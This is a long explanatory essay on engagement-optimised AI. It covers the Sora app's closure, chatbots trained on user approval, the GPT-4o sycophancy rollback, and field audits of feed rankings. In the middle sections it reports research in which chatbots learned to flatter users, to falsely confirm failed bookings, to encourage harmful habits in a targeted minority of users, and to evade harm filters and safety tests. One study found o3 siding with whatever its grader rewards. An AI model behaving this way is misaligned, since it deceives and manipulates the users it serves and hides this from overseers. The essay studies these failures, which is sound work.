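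Cost was one obstacle to generating a separate feed for each person. Sacra's investment research piece *Why Sora failed* estimates that a ten-second Sora clip cost about $1.30 and took about 40 minutes of processing on specialised chips. At that price, 300 new clips a day for one viewer would cost $390. A clip that a million people watch costs almost nothing per viewing, so a company has good reason to generate for large groups first, and smaller groups would become worthwhile if generation became cheaper.

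### Sora's six-month test

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first only on Apple devices in the United States and Canada. Users could make short videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through what others had made.

In *Sora 2*, the post that announced the Sora app, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people might end up "sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). He said that most users, looking back over the previous six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it could not fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

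This was a test of considered judgement, with a stated consequence for failure, but it would have been hard to run well. Users would have had to imagine six months without the app, and a survey of current users would have missed anyone who had disliked Sora enough to quit. On its launch page, OpenAI also promised to poll users periodically on their wellbeing, but it does not appear to have published any results.

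Another of Altman's principles was that Sora should help people reach long-term goals, such as getting fit. He added that OpenAI would also help users who "just want to doom scroll and be angry", as long as they thought it was time well spent. OpenAI could not tell from behaviour alone which users thought so.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026) describes a ranking that was meant to favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", and videos from people with some connection to the user. Users could also tell the feed in plain words what they were in the mood for (covered in a later section). Yet the signals that OpenAI said it might use included views, likes, comments and the past engagement of a video's author. They also included requests to see less of something, and remixes, in which one user adapts another's video.

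OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders could not tell how much a remix counted compared with a view. A remix shows that someone made something, but the number of remixes is still a measure of behaviour. A feed that maximised remixes would favour videos that are easy to imitate, whether or not people were glad to have made the copies.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, just under six months after launching the app. A spokesperson cited the company's focus and its growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The research team would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help develop robots. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that all the leading AI companies were short of processing power and that OpenAI was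 giving priority to business products. None of these reasons shows that Sora had failed Altman's test. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney was to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Altman gave the same explanation on a podcast in early April. "It's all about compute," he said, according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to put its computing power into automated researchers. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, he compared the decision to the period of GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI shut down successful projects to concentrate on something more important. None of these statements mentions the six-month promise.

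Sora was also losing money, although reports differ on how much. The Wall Street Journal put its cost at about $1 million a day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Sacra puts it at $15 million a day, as does PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), which adds that the app earned only $1.4 million in its lifetime. Even at $1 million a day, that income would have paid for less than two days. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said Sora had fallen behind competing video generators.

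Worries about the content may have contributed to the app's closure. The Journal reported that people inside OpenAI were increasingly concerned that low-quality engagement videos could damage its brand, though a company can worry about its brand without considering whether users are better off. Altman also said that OpenAI had considered moving Sora into ChatGPT, but had realised that the incentives would lead to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". He did not give this as the reason for closing the app.

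The headline of The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) says that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but the article attributes the closure to computing costs. It recounts how Altman made himself use TikTok while OpenAI was building Sora. Ten minutes before bed grew to an hour, and then to three hours on a Saturday afternoon. He said he was "really enjoying it in the moment like a drug", and deleted the app. His engagement and enjoyment were both high, but on reflection he thought he should stop.

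The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other software use the video generator. It is not known whether most users felt that Sora had improved their lives.

### Meta's Vibes

Meta had launched Vibes in its Meta AI chatbot app about a week before Sora. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, describes downloading the app in October and immediately seeing an endless stream of videos, including a breakdancing mouse, a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish. The mouse video had 1,000 likes but only 12 comments, most of which made no sense.

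Sora's users had chosen to download a video app, but someone who installed Meta AI for its chatbot could find the Vibes feed already playing, so early viewing figures for Vibes would be weak evidence that people wanted it. Dorn was writing roughly two weeks after the launch, too soon to tell whether viewers would keep coming back. Meta also relies less on Vibes to find an audience for generated video than OpenAI did on the Sora app, because such videos can spread on Instagram, which has three billion monthly users according to Sacra.

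### Whether viewers tire of generated video

The hyperslop argument depends on people continuing to watch, and Sora's history gives some reason to doubt that they will. The app passed a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT did. Monthly downloads peaked at more than three million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to Appfigures data reported by IBTimes UK. According to the Journal, the number of users fell from about a million to about 500,000 and never recovered. PetaPixel concluded that "the novelty wore off".

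The fall in users is better evidence of this than the fall in downloads, because someone who likes an app downloads it only once. But it has other possible explanations. After criticism of fake celebrity videos, OpenAI stopped people from using celebrities' likenesses without consent, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says such limits reduced interest in the app. Many people may also have enjoyed making a few videos of themselves without wanting to watch everyone else's.

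Viewers may have watched generated videos elsewhere. Sacra reports that people mostly saw them on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users, while the Sora app had about five million a month. Sacra's figure for Sora is well above the Journal's, perhaps because the two count users over different periods. Someone who deleted Sora could still have seen the same clips on Instagram, among videos of real people and places.

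If viewers got bored with one style, the loop would not necessarily stop, because a generator can easily switch to another. Sora doesn't show how well this would work, because users came up with the ideas for its videos and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no system tuned them for engagement.

Losing bored viewers might not persuade the company to stop, because total viewing would still rise by 35% if half the audience left and the rest watched 2.7 times as much.

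## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Several companies have already built a simple text version of the loop that critics fear for AI video. A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings, or from how long people keep talking, is a feed that writes its own items, with each reply as an item and the user's rating or next message as the engagement. The chatbot also has more personal information about its users than a video feed does, because people describe their marriages, debts and illnesses to it in their own words.

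The best-known fault of these systems is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them more than the facts justify.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023, its chatbot was a small language model trained further on novels. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used engagement to choose the chatbot's replies. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted whether each reply would keep the user talking, and the app showed the one with the highest score. An ordinary feed ranks its candidates in the same way, but here they were newly written for each message.

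In A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A 30-day test on new users compared three versions of the scoring model with having no scoring model at all:

| What the scoring model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

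The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a company that looked only at length would have chosen the wrong version even by commercial standards. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves, but they did not measure whether the app benefited its users.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Chai's method left the chatbot itself unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta went further and retrained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots in a live A/B test, with at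 least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained on hearts said goodbye more often because users tend to give a heart when a conversation has ended well. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. The training therefore favoured farewells, even in conversations that were not over. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, since a farewell often follows a good conversation but does not make it good.

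The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms, at 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, while about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye". The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the smaller weight. The heart-predicting model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal.

Chai rewarded its chatbot for long conversations, which created an incentive to avoid goodbyes, whereas Meta's reward for heart reactions favoured saying goodbye sooner. Neither proxy measured whether users had finished what they came to do.

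### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the problem worse. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Because the update changed several things at once, it is not clear how much of the effect came from the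 ratings.

The results of OpenAI's general behaviour tests looked good before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Such tests use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups would probably do well whether or not its advice had improved. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later said the decision was "the wrong call".

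By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to try some updates on volunteers first.

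In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalise a flattering reply if the user later regretted it. But if OpenAI judged satisfaction by whether people came back, the change would also reward a chatbot for making them dependent on it.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

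Meta's researchers kept the weight on hearts low, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training instead continues until approval stops rising. It used simulated users because doing this with real people would have been expensive and might have harmed them.

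They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it, covering 28 narrower topics, or sub-environments, in four settings:

| Setting | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 12 | 76,800 | To encourage harmful habits |
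| Booking a trip, table or event | 4 | 12,800 | To hide failed bookings |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | 25,600 | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | To agree with extreme views |

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot answered a sample of the simulated users, in conversations of one or two replies.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
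3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. They updated the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Before training, the chatbot had behaved well almost everywhere, except that it misbehaved in some of the conversations about risky actions and agreed too readily about politics. It could find higher-scoring replies only through random variation in what it wrote, but that variation was enough to produce the harmful behaviour.

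In the booking setting, the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never tried to book, or discouraged the trip with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to manage the inventory so nobody would notice. Users who asked about risky actions were less certain what they wanted, and the chatbot made them much more likely to go ahead.

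This is wireheading without user tampering, because the chatbot exploited users' existing tastes. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" for this reason. The behaviour also did not require planning, since the conversations were short. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful.

### Targeting a small minority

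Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Exploitable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their habit, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, like those a memory feature might keep. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

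Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and to behave normally with everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of exploitable users fell.

The word "gullible" might have made exploitable users too easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues with an even mix of the two kinds of user. In one version, the notes differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original experiment. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

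### Why two per cent is enough

Suppose that exploitable users approve of 40% of ordinary replies and 90% of harmful ones. If they make up 2% of users and only they receive the harmful replies, average approval rises by:

0.02 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.01

This is a tiny gain, but nothing in the reward offsets it, because the other 98% get the same replies as before. A company watching the average would see a slight improvement. Someone reading 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of seeing no exploitable user.

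The choice of training examples can strengthen the effect. In each round of training, Williams and colleagues use the highest-rated 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If harmful replies led the exploitable 2% of users to give the highest ratings, their conversations could make up nearly a third of those examples.

If harmful replies reduced approval among the other users by 0.3, giving them to everybody would lower average approval by about 0.28. The chatbot gains approval by being harmful only when it has a cue that separates exploitable users from the others well enough. With these numbers, more than 37.5% of the people who show the cue must be exploitable. The table shows how strong the cue has to be for that.

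| Exploitable share of all users | How much more common the cue must be among them |
|---|---|
| 50% | No cue needed |
| 10% | 5.4 times |
| 2% | 29 times |
| 1 in 300 | 179 times |

The notes in the experiment easily met this standard, because the researchers had asked for the telling trait in every exploitable user's notes and its opposite in everyone else's. Real people give weaker and more ambiguous signs, which offers some protection when exploitable users are rare. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations can combine more signs, which weakens this protection.

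### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, so a company that relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

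The researchers then asked another language model to judge each conversation, and removed the ones it considered harmful before training. They tested several versions, including one that used a written set of principles and one that trained the chatbot against the rejected replies. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which earned good ratings. The judge usually failed to flag this, even though it could see the failed booking and had instructions that hiding such an error was deceptive. Such a filter leaves conversations that score well and do not look harmful to the judge, so it can favour subtler manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations,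 but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests often failed to detect the change. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained chatbots frequently scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, any difference in scores disappeared. The tests consisted of quiz questions, requests for feedback on poems and sentences to complete, so they lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Yet the behaviour did spread beyond the situations used in training. A chatbot trained only to advise on risky actions also gave false booking confirmations.

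Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have helped. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had to use an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Whether larger models would learn the same thing

These results all come from a simulation built to make exploitation possible. The booking tool never worked, and users who took the risky action always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They also did not use a separate safety reward like Meta's, which might have restrained the chatbot better than mixing in safety examples.

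The main chatbot had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers found the same pattern in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which had 27 billion. All of these are far smaller than the leading commercial models. A larger model might be better at recognising that a user needs help, but also at working out what will earn a good rating.

Some evidence on this comes from o3, a much more capable OpenAI model, although its training rewarded success at tasks rather than users' approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its work) to reward. The two aims produce the same behaviour in normal training, so researchers cannot tell them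 apart by watching the model.

To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. They ran this experiment on versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

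| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader, averaged across 14 coding tests, also increased over the run. In a separate comparison, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

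The experiment suggests that a capable model can learn a general tendency to satisfy whatever is scoring it. If users' ratings were the score, such a model might behave well in a safety test just because it expected the test to reward good behaviour. The experiment does not show that o3 would flatter anyone, because it used unfinished versions of the model and the grader was a program, not a person asking for advice.

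### How real people respond to flattery

The simulation also assumes that some people reward replies that are bad for them. Experiments with real people support a milder version of this assumption. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often 11 leading models told people they had acted rightly. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. When readers had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

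In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that flattered or one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Controlling for personality, age, attitudes to AI and other traits hardly changed the results, so the effect does not seem to be confined to a few gullible people.

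The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and they might have apologised the following week anyway. But it shows that a company training on ratings or return visits would reward the flattering version. Asking users later for their considered judgement (the subject of another section) might not expose the problem, because someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that they were right may still approve of the conversation on reflection.

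A longer experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,400 American adults for three weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems, which were chosen to include doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The conclusion, given in the title, suggests flattery may affect how people feel about human company as well as how they judge a single dispute.

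Records of ordinary use show which conversations people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude without the researchers seeing the text. They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse or several crises at once. Vulnerable people would not necessarily reward bad advice, so this figure cannot replace the 2% in the simulation.

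In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems had a higher than average share of thumbs-ups. Ratings were also above average where people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's words or accepted its moral judgements, often with signs of regret. In a typical case, someone had sent a message Claude had drafted and then felt it did not sound like them. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that the user notices during the conversation, but not harm the user notices later or never.

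These observational data have the usual weaknesses. Only some users leave ratings, the classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that take over the user's judgement, and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers included about as many of these replies as a random selection would have, so the model neither favoured them, as the users' ratings seemed to, nor screened them out.

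## Testing a live feed for these faults

Complaints about feeds often combine four claims that need different evidence:

1. The feed gets people to spend more time on a service.
2. People spend more time there than they want to.
3. The feed changes what people like or believe.
4. It does so because the change earns more engagement later.

Field experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X support the claim about time. Another supports the claim that people use feeds more than they want to, although it measured social media use as a whole, not the effect of ranking. The evidence on changed beliefs is mixed. X's ranking shifted some political opinions, but a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. The claim of user tampering, that a feed changes people because doing so increases its reward, still rests on simulations like the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

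An auditor can choose among five main tests:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the ranking on or off for a random group | Effects on use, content and opinions over weeks or months | Changes in users from before the test, and changes in what creators make |
| Replaying a user's history with bots | How the feed responds to different behaviour | Any effect on a person |
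| Keeping a random group on an old version (a holdout group) | Slow changes in habits and retention | Changes that reach both groups |
| Paying people to use a service less | Habit and weak self-control | Which part of the service is responsible |
| Reading internal documents | What the company measured and aimed for | Anything the company did not study |

### Switching the ranking off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run during the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

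The volunteers were heavy users. Those who kept the normal ranking spent 73% more time a day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). Removing the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

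Some of that time went to other feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, nearly eight additional hours in total over the study. An audit of a single app can therefore overstate how much time the app's ranking takes from the rest of a person's life.

The chronological feed was less engaging, but it was not clearly better for people. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts by 43% and increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that Facebook's mixture of posts from friends, groups and pages makes sense only with some ranking, and that a chronological feed does nothing to limit people who post constantly. Because the experiment compares engagement ranking with no ranking, it cannot show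 how people would have spent their time with a ranking built on their considered judgement.

Meta's own researchers worked on the study. The company could reject a design only if it was impractical or raised legal or privacy concerns, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the professor who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence, according to Iyer.

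*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoided that problem by working without the company. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks; 4,965 completed the study. Because about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off.

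Switching the ranked feed on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, which could have been chance. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The index came from survey answers, so it is a rougher measure than the time Meta's systems recorded.

The effect of switching a feed to chronological order may also depend on when an auditor does it. In a simulation of retweeting, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed reduced engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average but increased it in about a third of the months. If real feeds vary as much, a one-month test could get the direction of the average effect wrong.

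### Use beyond what people want

A tester cannot tell from a fall in viewing time whether users wanted the minutes they lost. One way to find out is to ask people to make choices for their future selves, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They offered payments for using social media less, and also offered a tool for limiting one's own future screen time.

Temporarily paying people to use an app less can reveal habit. If someone still uses the app less after the payments stop, part of her earlier use came from having used it before. Weak self-control can show up when people choose to limit their own use, because someone who expects to stop when she wants to has no reason to set a limit in advance.

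Letting people set limits reduced their use substantially. Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid too little attention to how using an app builds a habit, and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. They fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be about 37 minutes a day.

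The 31% figure depends on the model, since no experiment can observe how long the same people would have scrolled with perfect self-control. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, June 2026) puts the share at about one-third, but it draws on the same experiment, so it is not an independent estimate.

Participants seemed to benefit from using their phones less. According to SIEPR's *Hooked on your smartphone?*, they reported being less likely to lose sleep, procrastinate on their phones, or use them to distract themselves from anxiety. People in such an experiment know they are cutting down, which may affect their answers.

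Even with a share of 31%, social media could leave people better off overall. In the two-self model described earlier, a user who wants ten items and watches 14.5 has an unwanted share of 31%, which corresponds to a moreishness of about 0.82. If her time is worth 0.5 per item, she ends up 2.75 ahead, compared with 5 if she had stopped at ten. The economic model defines self-control differently, so this comparison is only rough.

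The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the ranking from other possible causes of unwanted use, such as notifications, messages or boredom. An auditor could isolate the ranking's effect by randomly assigning people to different rankings and offering everyone the same tool for setting limits. If people with one ranking set limits more often, or set stricter ones, that would be evidence that the ranking itself caused unwanted use.

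### Opinions and the accounts people follow

The chronological feeds in the 2020 election study did not significantly change political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Iyer reports that a parallel experiment on Facebook reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. These large, careful studies are evidence against the idea that a few months of a different ranking will change most people's politics.

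Tests that switch users to a chronological feed are weaker evidence about the effects of earlier years of ranking. Suppose a feed turned a casual gardener into an enthusiast who now follows 40 gardening accounts. After the switch, she would still see posts from those accounts, and an auditor would find that her interest in gardening had not changed.

The experiment on X found this kind of pattern. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

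| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant. That comparison had about three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significance.

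Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The researchers worked out what each person would have seen on a chronological feed. That feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent the summer with the ranking than for those who had not, so switching the ranking off would not have removed those posts.

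This is the clearest field evidence that a feed's ranking can change what people choose later, but it has limits. People who had actively chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure, such as wanting more control, and they may react differently to the same posts. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected how strongly people identified with a party or how they felt about the other side. The results also depend on what X promoted in 2023, and another service might promote something else.

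Other tests have changed one kind of content instead of the whole ranking. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered X's "For You" feed as people used it. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of partisan hostility or hostility to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. After participants had used X normally for three days, the extension changed how many flagged posts some of them saw over the next week. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

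Pushing flagged posts down the feed reduced exposure to them by 91% and made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Adding flagged posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American public opinion. Anger changed by about five points out of 100 in surveys shown within the feed, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. The researchers did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

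*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people recruited by survey companies between July and October 2024. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. According to the paper's subtitle, the rankings reduced polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which agrees with the browser-extension study.

These results are consistent with the finding that X's own ranking left feelings about the other party unchanged. The extension removed or added one kind of post, whereas turning on the full ranking changed entertainment, news and politics together, so the ranking could include posts that make people more hostile without increasing their hostility overall.

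Taking people off a service removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. In one such experiment, researchers randomly chose some of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to stay off the service for the six weeks before the 2020 election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivating Facebook reduced self-reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. They add that a 2018 deactivation experiment reduced political polarisation. Such results are consistent with a lasting effect of followed accounts, though people who deactivate also lose their friends' posts, groups and adverts.

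### How much users' own choices explain

Researchers cannot tell from a viewing log whether the feed led someone to extreme videos or they would have found them anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) by having software take over from real people partway through their viewing histories.

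They began with browsing records from a panel of American desktop users and selected 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos, so the recommendation system had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices:

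- one always took the top video in the sidebar
- one chose at random from 30 videos in the sidebar
- one chose at random from 15 videos on the homepage

The bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. The bots' videos also did not become more extreme as the sequence went on. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

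In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. The sidebar stopped reflecting the old history after about 30 videos. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history delayed the change further.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch on YouTube, and that its recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. This is strong evidence against the popular claim that the recommendation system draws ordinary viewers steadily towards extremism. The finding applies to YouTube after the company changed its system in 2019, and the study's bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

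The method treats whatever the real person went on to watch as her preference. That person had used YouTube for months or years, and its past recommendations may have helped form her tastes and subscriptions. In the experiment on X, a few weeks of ranking did change whom people followed. Researchers can use bots to measure what a feed adds to a person's present preferences, but not to find out where those preferences came from.

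They also measured partisanship, which is a different fault from wasted time. A feed that steered someone from far-right commentary to prank clips would count as moderating by the YouTube study's measure, even if it kept her watching for twice as long.

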